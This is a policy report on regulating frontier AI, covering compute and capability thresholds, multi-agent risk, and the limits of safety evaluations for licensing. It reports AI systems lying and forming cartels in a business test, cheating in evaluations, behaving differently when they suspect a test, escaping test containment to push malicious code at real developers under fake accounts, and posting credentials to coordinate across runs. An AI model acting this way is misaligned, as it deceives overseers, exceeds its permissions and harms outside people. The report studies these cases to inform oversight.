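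Networks of agents are difficult to insure because many agents may fail at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss in a given year. If they fail independently, the insurer can expect about 100 claims, worth $1 million. If they all run on one model and share a flaw, there might instead be a 1% chance of 10,000 claims, worth $100 million. The average annual cost is the same, but an insurer that prepared only for the first case could go bankrupt in the second.

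Anderson thinks AI companies underestimate this kind of shared failure. Misaligned behaviour can spread from agent to agent, or something in a shared environment can trigger it in many agents at once. Compulsory insurance therefore makes most sense for ordinary losses, where it could pay victims up to a fixed limit without proof of fault. It would be a poor substitute for safety rules when a loss could bankrupt the insurer.

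### Five areas for action

In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* announced recommendations for governing networks of agents. They draw on a workshop that the foundation held with the Brookings Institution in Paris, and cover five areas:

1. **Identify.** Develop standard agent IDs and registries of models. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz compare this to ship tracking, which shows a vessel's location, owner and past routes.
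2. **Evaluate.** Test how agents behave with other systems, including whether they fight, collude or give in to hostile agents.
3. **Monitor.** Watch networks continuously and contain problems automatically, at the speed of the agents.
4. **Report.** Find and report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
5. **Incentivise.** Use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward responsible behaviour.

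Evaluation may be where developers can improve fastest. Anderson found very few multi-agent tests in the safety reports that developers publish with their models. One was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents compete in business. In this test, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Opus 4.8. A multi-agent test can therefore reveal a fault that the developer can fix.

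The article in AI Frontiers proposes extending reporting beyond incidents with "model deployment cards", which would describe how agents behave after release. These could reveal a gradual rise in, say, cancelled jobs or false claims, even if no single case was serious enough to report. The article also discusses restricting what agents can do in the financial system, so that a rogue agent could not easily build up a large sum.

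The five areas still need to be divided among developers, deployers, platforms and governments. *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation's notice for a follow-up seminar on September 10, lists this as a discussion question.

The memo's full title includes the word "thresholds", but the announcement gives no figure that would trigger any of these duties. Counting agents would not be enough, because a thousand agents that sort photographs need less oversight than three that control a power grid. A regulator could start with platforms where agents from different owners can move large sums or control essential services, and require those platforms to arrange joint tests, monitoring and insurance.

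## How to define the capability being regulated

Many proposals for networks of agents don't specify when their duties would begin. Laws and bills for single models do set triggers, but these differ so much that a company can face strict duties under one law and none under another. There are five main kinds of trigger, and each can cover harmless systems or miss dangerous ones.

| Trigger | What it measures | When it can be known | What it wrongly covers | What it misses |
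|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The arithmetic used to train a model | From the plan, before training | A mediocre model trained wastefully | A model trained efficiently or copied from a stronger one |
| Measured capability | Scores on chosen tests | Once there is a model to test | A model that does well on tests but could do little harm | An ability that nobody tested or that the model hid |
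| Developer size or spending | The company's resources | From its accounts, before training | A rich company with weak models | A small company with a strong model |
| Degree of autonomy | How much a system does without people | Once someone has given it tools and instructions | A simple program that runs unattended | A model that only gives advice, but gives it to a terrorist |
| General description | Whatever a court or agency takes the words to mean | Often only after a dispute | An ordinary chatbot, if the court reads the words broadly | A dangerous specialist, or a general system that lacks one skill |

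A rule can use compute or spending as a trigger before training starts, but they are the least informative measures of what a model can do. The triggers most directly related to the danger usually require a finished model, which is too late for a law meant to prevent its development.

### How much compute the leading models use

The US threshold of 10^26 operations comes from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, since revoked. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that order inspired the high thresholds in US bills. The first model believed to have exceeded 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). So in 2023 the threshold was a reasonable way to separate future models from existing ones.

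A threshold of 10^26 operations now looks too high. On December 4, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that. Some of them had advanced the frontier, and some used far less than 10^26, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The operation counts include the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong.

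A commenter there points out that "most" does not rule out the possibility that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, used more. One run above the threshold would be enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act. But duties that apply to each frontier model, such as the public report, would not apply to its smaller models, however capable they were.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because the rules relied solely on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. That may be right, but the amount of compute used to train OpenAI's lead model is not public, and McCandlish admits that Anthropic cannot see other developers' figures. His broader argument is stronger. Better algorithms explain much of the recent progress, and AI systems are doing more of the work on them, so models could keep improving quickly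 without much larger training runs.

Anthropic supported a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations in California as a starting point, and since June it has proposed 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. This makes the proposal look less self-serving, although the lower threshold would also cover competitors that are currently exempt.

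### What a compute count misses

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers teach it to reason, follow instructions and use tools, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of the compute, according to an article by the research group Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. At that time, more compute usually meant a better model.

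Post-training has weakened the link between training compute and capability. OpenAI's o1 was probably built on GPT-4o, with extra training in reasoning that took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. At its high setting, which also generates more reasoning before answering, o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that the same amount of extra pretraining would have achieved almost nothing. A law that adds together the compute from both stages gives equal weight to operations that differ greatly in how much they improve a model.

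Compute is harder to count for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability using 3% of the compute. Suppose a teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and its student took 3 × 10^25. Only the teacher crosses the US threshold. A company that owns both models is covered anyway, but a competitor that trained its student on the teacher's answers might not be.

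ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from US models and methods. Distillation accounts for only part of this advantage, since followers can also copy training methods that others paid to discover. Little of the benefit would appear in a count of the follower's own compute.

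Laws also differ in which compute they count. Generating synthetic training text took about a quarter of the pretraining budget for Microsoft's phi-4. The EU counts compute used this way, but Biden's executive order did not. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention synthetic data, teacher models, or reward models. Reward models are separate models that grade attempts during reinforcement learning, and they can take a lot of compute to build.

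A developer can also make a finished model more capable by using more compute each time it runs. The model can reason for longer, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a model trained with 10^24 operations uses these methods to match one trained with 10^26. The first model would be just within the draft treaty's ceiling. None of the thresholds Ansari reviews, including the EU's, covers the compute used to run a model.

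This extra compute costs money for every answer, so it may be too expensive for a service with millions of customers. But someone who wants a single pathogen design needs only one good answer. Tools also add ability, and giving a model a web browser or somewhere to run code requires no further training.

### Compute as a first filter

The best defence of compute thresholds is that they are a way to choose which models to examine more closely. Epoch AI points out that an auditor can check the amount of compute after training, and that the figure is largely comparable across companies. Ansari also considers thresholds useful for screening, though not enough by themselves.

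A compute threshold needs to be more accurate when crossing it has more serious consequences. Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a harmless model trained with more than 10^25 operations must do some tests and paperwork and can argue for an exemption, so a crude measure is tolerable. Under the Sanders bill, crossing the same threshold would stop development, which makes a crude measure much less tolerable.

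Even a filter becomes less useful if it catches too many models. In 2025 Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Epoch AI counted only notable models and expected about 30 above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its 2030 forecast ranged from 61 if investment stalled to 528 if it boomed.

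These forecasts depend partly on outsiders' estimates of companies' compute use, and McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated Anthropic's. The forecasts may therefore count too many models above 10^26. If so, the 10^26 threshold will be easier for regulators to administer than the forecasts suggest, but only because it will miss more of the best models.

Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, which would cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. The drawback is that a model does not become safer when a competitor trains a bigger one. A moving threshold could exempt a model from regulation just as more people learned how to misuse it.

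The growing number of large models is a reason to raise a fixed threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The FRONTIER Act directs the Under Secretary to consider algorithmic efficiency when setting thresholds, but allows the office only to raise them. Anthropic (2026) proposes a review at least once a year and accepts that a capability threshold may be needed as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

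David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, thinks a threshold of 10^25 operations is far too low. He puts leading models at around 10^27, a hundred times higher, and argues that the lower figure would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October he had warned that a bill written by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

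Kaplan's disclosure, four days after Sacks repeated his objection, weakens the comparison with 10^27. If several of the best models used less than 10^26, a threshold of 10^25 is within a factor of ten of them. Anthropic's June plan also covers only companies with high AI revenue or research spending, so a start-up would be exempt if the bill keeps that test. Sacks's objection would be much stronger without it.

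### Measuring the model instead

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss as a measure that lies between compute and capability. Pretraining loss shows how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Companies would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms. A developer can also measure it before post-training begins.

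Kaplan replied that loss does not measure whatever reinforcement learning adds. The figures below, from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
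| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the strongest of the four models. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* also reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different data, so their losses may not be comparable.

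A limit on loss could also give companies a reason to do less pretraining and more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to pursue rewards in unwanted ways if the training tasks are badly designed. Kaplan notes that Anthropic's larger models have tended to score lower on automated tests for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A rule that favoured small models with heavy post-training might therefore make models less safe. The evidence is uncertain because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

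A law could use the capability score itself. Epoch AI publishes its index with a range of uncertainty for each model. Suppose Congress required a licence for models scoring above 160. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, with a range of about 159 to 165, and GPT-5.4 Pro scores 158.6, with a range of about 156 to 161. The law would require a licence for the first and not the second, although either model's true score could be on the other side of the threshold. A sensible statute would specify whether a model needs a licence when its range includes the threshold.

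Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that a one-degree rise in temperature is the same amount of warming wherever it starts, but nobody can show that one more point on an AI index always represents the same improvement. This matters less for a fixed threshold, which only requires the index to rank models correctly. It matters more for a rule about sudden jumps, such as the proposal to restrict any group of agents whose abilities grow too fast, because a ten-point jump could be trivial at one end of the scale and alarming at the other.

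Defining capability relative to earlier models avoids a fixed number but creates another loophole. Anthropic would require a new public report when a model is "materially more capable" in a risk category than the developer's earlier ones. A company could release ten slightly better models and argue that none was materially better than the one before it. Each new model should instead be compared with the last model that had a full report.

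Kaplan favours combining several measures, including capability scores after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. This combination is harder to game than any single number. But a developer also needs to know which combination of results triggers a duty, which a list of measures does not specify.

### Turning "human-level" into a score

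General descriptions of a capability name what lawmakers worry about and stay current when training methods change, but they are easy to leave vague. OpenAI's plan, for example, applies to the "most capable" models, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that the plan specifies its override of state law in far more detail than its thresholds or measurement methods.

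*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, the paper tests ten equally weighted abilities drawn from a psychological theory of human intelligence: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

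GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it could not keep learning from experience as a person does. The separate scores are more informative than the total, because a system could reach 90% without being able to store any new long-term memories.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, from March 2026, also lists ten abilities, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (awareness of one's own knowledge and thinking). Evaluators would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults, using questions kept out of training data. They would then show where a system falls in the human range for each ability. The resulting profile has no pass mark. The company offered $200,000 in prizes for better tests of five of the abilities, so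 it evidently thought at the time that those five lacked good ones.

Neither scale would work well as the legal definition in the Sanders bill, which covers AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". On Hendrycks's scale, "most" could mean six of its ten domains. But the scale stops at 100%, so a system far better than any person would get the same score as one that matched a well-educated adult. Google DeepMind's profile could show that a system beat everyone in the sample, but not by how much.

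The weights are also wrong for a safety law. A company could avoid a 100% score by building a system that cannot hear, which would make it little safer. A system that is excellent at hacking but has a poor memory would score well below a harmless generalist. An agency could still use some of the separate results, for example to require closer inspection of a system that matches most adults at reasoning, long-term memory and planning, though such a match would be a poor basis for a prison sentence.

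The EU's approach is more practical. It combines a general description of the capability with a compute threshold and allows exceptions. Most companies can tell early from the threshold whether the rules cover their model, and officials can use the general description to regulate a capable model trained with less compute, though the Commission has to notice that model first.

### Regulating the developer

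A trigger based on the company suits duties about how the company is run. For example, OpenAI's failure to run its monitors during the Hugging Face tests was a management problem that would have been just as serious with a slightly smaller model. Epoch AI also suggests regulating organisations to avoid having to define compute, which is becoming harder.

Accountants already measure revenue and spending, and a company can estimate next year's figures. The FRONTIER Act adds together the accounts of a developer and its affiliates, so a company could not stay under the threshold by splitting itself up. It counts money spent on training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. A company that spends more on security and evaluation therefore moves slightly closer to the threshold, but this is unlikely to affect anyone's decisions when the threshold is $10 billion.

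A financial threshold alone would cover a carmaker that had spent billions on driver-assistance software. The law therefore needs a second condition, that the company develops general-purpose models, but it need not include a minimum for very large training runs. Small developers are harder to cover. A start-up that distilled a leading model could have a dangerous product and almost no revenue, and a financial threshold low enough to include it would also burden hundreds of harmless firms.

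Separate triggers for separate duties would be better than requiring both a spending and a compute threshold for every duty, which lets a company escape all of them by falling below either one. A company that develops general-purpose models and spends over $1 billion a year on AI could be required to monitor its internal agents, protect its models and report incidents, whatever the size of its latest model. The duty to test a particular model could depend on compute or measured ability, even if the developer is a start-up.

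### Limits on autonomy

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose regulating how independently a system acts, separately from how intelligent it is. They measure three things:

- **Preference rigidity** is how consistently the system sticks to its preferences from one task to another.
- **Independent operation** is how far it proceeds without asking a person.
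- **Goal persistence** is how long it keeps trying after its first attempts fail.

One proposal is to measure properties such as an AI system's independence with probes, simple programs trained to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. One probe would measure the current level of a property, and another would adjust the activity until that level matched a target. A regulator could then set a low limit on independence for agents that run a power station and a higher one for research assistants. It could also set a ceiling that no system may exceed, and insurers could charge more for systems close to it.

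This score is more relevant to loss of control than compute is. Regulating by it would let people use a very capable model that waits for instructions, which a ban on precursor traits might not. But Boddy and Joseph accept that their method still needs testing, and nobody has shown that a score of, say, 0.4 would mean the same thing in two different models.

The software around a model can also give a system traits that the model lacks. A short script that restarts an agent whenever it gives up makes the system persistent, even if a probe finds little persistence in the model. Low independence does not make an agent safe if it takes orders from the wrong source, as one did in the Hugging Face attack when another agent told it to go ahead.

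Limits on permissions, like those in the Singaporean and Chinese guidelines, are easier to check. A rule could require human approval for payments above $10,000, or require an agent to stop after eight hours unless someone renews its task. But such limits apply to one deployment at a time, and a government cannot use them to identify, before training, which models will need limits.

### One company under five frameworks

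Suppose a company has earned $8 billion in revenue, nearly all of it from AI, and spent $12 billion on AI, both spread evenly over the past three years. It sells its models in the US and the EU. Its largest model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, which would take about ten weeks on ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second.

| Framework | Trigger | Is the company covered? | What follows |
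|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Yes, by a factor of six | It must notify the Commission, assess risks and report serious incidents, unless it wins an exemption |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations, then revenue and spending | No | Nothing |
| Anthropic's plan | More than 10^25 operations, plus over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Yes | It must test for four risks, publish the results and hire an independent evaluator |
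| Sanders bill | More than 10^25 operations for the pause, or any precursor trait for the ban | Yes for the pause, and probably for the ban if the model can do AI research | It must stop development, and may have to remove abilities or give up the model |
| Draft treaty | More than 10^24 operations | Yes, by a factor of 60 | It could not train such a model, but could keep using one trained before the treaty |

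Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would not need a safety framework, an audit or an assessor. It easily meets both financial tests for the top tier, $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, but those tests apply only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, which it has not. For the same reason, the state laws in California, New York and Illinois would not cover it.

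If the company then trained the model with a little over 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the company would go from having no duties to being in the strictest tier. It would have a strong reason to stop training just below the threshold, or to train two specialised models instead of one general one. A threshold on spending alone would avoid this problem, because the company could not stay below $10 billion without giving up much of its research.

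### Ten thousand copies

Suppose the company runs 10,000 copies of the model internally, and they cooperate on designing its successor. If the model uses 400 billion parameters to produce each token and each copy produces 50 tokens a second, the group performs about 4 × 10^17 operations a second. That is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations a year, more than the EU's threshold for training. None of this counts as training compute, because the model's parameters do not change.

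The copies would not affect the EU's trigger, but the company is already in the stricter tier and has to assess systemic risks. The Code of Practice lists collusion with other AI systems among the possible sources of those risks, so the assessment might have to cover the copies as a group, provided the Act applies to this internal use.

Anthropic's trigger would not change either. The company is already covered, so it would have to discuss automated research and the risks from internal use in its next six-monthly report, but the copies could have been working for almost six months by then.

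The FRONTIER Act would still not apply, because the compute used to run the copies would not count towards the 10^26 threshold. It would count if the company used the copies' successful attempts for reinforcement learning. The cost of the copies might count as AI development spending, but that makes no difference to a company that has already passed the financial tests.

The draft treaty's inspectors would know about the chips, because the group would need at least 400 H100s and an owner could keep only 16 undeclared. The group would probably need several times more than 400, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does. But the inspectors would mainly check that the chips were not training a model, which these chips would not be doing. The ban on research into better training methods would apply to the copies' work, although interviewing human researchers would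 be a poor way to discover it.

Only the Sanders bill has a trigger that the copies might set off. Together, 10,000 copies could "greatly accelerate" AI research, even if a single copy would speed it up only slightly. Whether the trigger applied would depend on whether a court treated the group as one system, as it would under the bill's definition of superintelligence.

A simpler trigger would be the amount of compute a company uses for agents doing AI research. This group would use about 10^24 operations a month. A law could require companies to file a confidential notice before starting work that would use, say, a tenth of that. The rule would also catch some companies with large teams of ordinary coding assistants, but filing a notice would be a small burden for them. The notice would prompt a regulator to look at what the agents were doing together, which a trigger based on training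 compute cannot do.

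## Whether present evaluations can support a licence

Once a law covers a model, someone has to decide whether its developer may go ahead, and a test must meet four conditions to support that decision. The result must predict what the model will do in real use (validity), another competent examiner must get about the same result (repeatability), the pass mark must be set in advance, and the examiner must have enough access to judge. A driving test meets all four fairly well because it takes place on real roads, two examiners would usually agree, learners know which faults mean failure, and the examiner sits in the car. Tests of frontier models have problems with all four, and some of the tests are dangerous to run.

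### Does a model behave the same way outside the test?

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

This shows that examiners cannot assume the model believes a test is a real situation, but it does not establish that suspicion made the model behave better. A model can consider whether it is being tested and dismiss the idea, or recognise a test and behave as usual. The figure comes from one test of a pre-release version, so it is not a general rate.

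To test whether suspicion of being evaluated affects behaviour, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on one task, but a licensing authority should worry about this effect.

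OpenAI found the opposite effect. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding work, as Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed what the test was about, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

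So awareness can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and an examiner cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. That makes the test useful for comparing models, but a licence depends on an absolute level of safety. A test could correctly rank one model above another even when both are too dangerous to release.

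Developers could at least report how much a model's awareness that it is being tested changes their results. Anthropic found signs of this awareness shaping the model's choices in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company said little about whether those choices were better or worse. A licensing authority could require developers to run important tests both with and without obvious clues that the model is being tested, and publish the difference.

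Models also cheat, which can inflate their scores. *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, from The Decoder, reports that all five models in one set of AISI hacking tests broke the rules, in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs. Asking the models afterwards did not reliably reveal whether they had cheated.

For now, alignment tests can support refusing a licence much better than granting one, because bad behaviour in a test is still good evidence of misalignment. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often decided that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It frequently attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They therefore recommend counting such behaviour as evidence of misalignment even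 when the model seems to think it is in a simulation.

### One model, several scores

A model's score depends partly on how many tokens it can use on a task, which examiners usually cap. One of AISI's tests, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an examiner who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none could do it.

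AISI also measures hacking tasks by how long they would take a person, and estimates the longest task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, this was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If a law required a licence for any model that could reliably complete an eight-hour hacking task, the same model would be exempt when tested with the smaller budget and covered when tested with the larger one.

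A law could fix the token budget for tests, which would make results easier to repeat. But a foreign intelligence service might spend far more than the examiner did. AISI is instead trying to find the point at which a larger budget stops helping. This is easy on a health benchmark, where every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. It is much harder for hacking. Tasks that take a person a week can require billions of tokens, so the examiner might run out of money while the score is still rising.

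Chance also affects evaluation results. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that one version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and an earlier version in three of ten. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete a task, but too few to measure how reliably it does so.

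Testing for rare failures takes far more runs. To be 95% confident that a model does something disastrous in fewer than one run in 1,000, an examiner needs about 3,000 runs without a disaster. At 30 million tokens per run, that is 90 billion tokens, and the estimate holds only if the model does not behave differently when it suspects a test.

### Who sets the pass mark?

AI companies mostly set their own safety standards at present. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from 2025, defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal group recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice.

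Even reaching the higher level does not stop a release. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for hacking and released it with what the company called its strongest safeguards yet, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That may be reasonable, since good safeguards reduce the harm a dangerous ability can do. But the decision then depends on whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, and the framework's general rule gives no number for that. A licence applicant also could not be allowed to rewrite the standard it has to meet, as OpenAI was doing with its framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

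Anthropic's biological tests show why an evaluation needs a clear pass mark. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's next biological threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with the decision but asks what result would have changed it. With evidence this mixed, an official who had not set a pass mark beforehand could justify either granting or refusing a licence.

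A numerical threshold helps only if the rule also specifies how to handle uncertainty. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic privately reported a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR later estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

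Suppose a law set a limit of two. Because the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, the company would fail if it had to prove that it was below the limit, but pass if the government had to prove that it was above. For a catastrophic risk, the company should have the burden of proof, since it controls most of the evidence.

### What an examiner can see

METR's estimate comes from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which is probably the best recent example of what an outsider can learn with good access. The work ran from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, staff surveys, internal documents and about 15 interviews, according to the extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

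METR estimated a speed-up of about two times but would not have been surprised if the true figure had been 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Anthropic could redact anything from the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore cannot check METR's detailed breakdown of the causes or its analysis of what might slow progress, or see the full description of the data it used. McCandlish said that publishing the details could help other companies speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR said the public had to rely on METR's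 judgement more than was ideal.

Redaction can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

Redaction is a smaller problem for a licence than for public debate, because an official could read the full report in confidence, and so could a judge if the company appealed. It matters more that METR needed Anthropic's consent. The company withheld a few items as too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews. A licensing authority would need a legal right to that information.

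Access to unpublished material improves the results. After seeing the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, METR concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". In May, METR (2026) had found that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. An examiner who saw only the published reports could easily have missed both problems.

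Evaluators also need enough time with a model. METR spent 11 weeks on essentially one question, while the US executive order and Hassabis's plan allow up to 30 days for a review. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers say they now get far less time with models before release than they used to. One solution is for examiners to work inside the company all year, so they know its systems before a new model is ready. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI support this, and OpenAI has announced some form of it, according to thezvi's *AI #197*.

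### Keeping the test contained

An examiner may have to switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability, which makes the test hazardous. Government examiners face this problem as well as companies. In late July, AISI gave seven models 122 attempts at breaking into simulated company networks, with live internet access. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that models took unauthorised actions outside the test in ten of those attempts.

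Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project from one fake account, vouched for the code from another, and sent the developers emails pressing them to accept it. They refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI shut down the tests within about an hour of a security alert. Live internet access was then standard in AISI's hacking tests but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

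OpenAI has interrupted its work twice. In August, it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks to strengthen its research environments after the Hugging Face incident. Its largest planned run stayed on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. After a research model later gained limited internet access, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

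OpenAI described the new containment rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training has no live internet connection, and the company's strongest models constantly look for ways out so that staff can close them. A central control can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Models must also pass a review before staff use and before public use.

These rules address the right problem, but the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. In a case like the Hugging Face attack, faster detection would probably help more than a faster switch.

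Better containment can also make a test less valid. A model without access to the real internet has to use a simulated one, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in simulated tools can reveal that a task is artificial. The best compromise is to test hacking ability in a sealed environment, where the main question is whether an attack works, and to study a model's usual behaviour mostly by monitoring it closely during real work. The law would need containment rules for both kinds of testing, and those rules should also bind government examiners.

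### Testing agents in groups

A licence for one agent is harder to judge when the agent works with others. With 20 types of agent, there are 1,140 possible groups of three (20 × 19 × 18 ÷ 6) and 184,756 possible groups of ten. Testing each group of three once on ten tasks in five settings would take 57,000 runs, or 570,000 if examiners repeated each test ten times. Whenever a developer updated one type of agent, 171 of the groups of three would need new tests.

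Examiners could limit testing to the most likely or most dangerous groups, but the results might not apply to other groups. In the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, a team's performance on one task was a poor predictor of its performance on another, even when the model stayed the same.

Examiners can also test how one agent responds to other agents in general. OpenAI, for example, checks whether its agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. An agent that reliably refuses should be safer in any group, so examiners would have far fewer combinations of agents to test. But this test would not detect harm from a series of requests that are each reasonable, or from a team in which every agent assumes that another has checked the work.

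Agents in supposedly separate test runs can begin to act as a group. During AISI's July tests, one Mythos 5 agent publicly posted its account credentials so that agents in other runs could use them, and later left instructions for coordinating. An examiner who counted those runs as independent attempts would have misjudged what one agent could do alone.

### Licensing on imperfect tests

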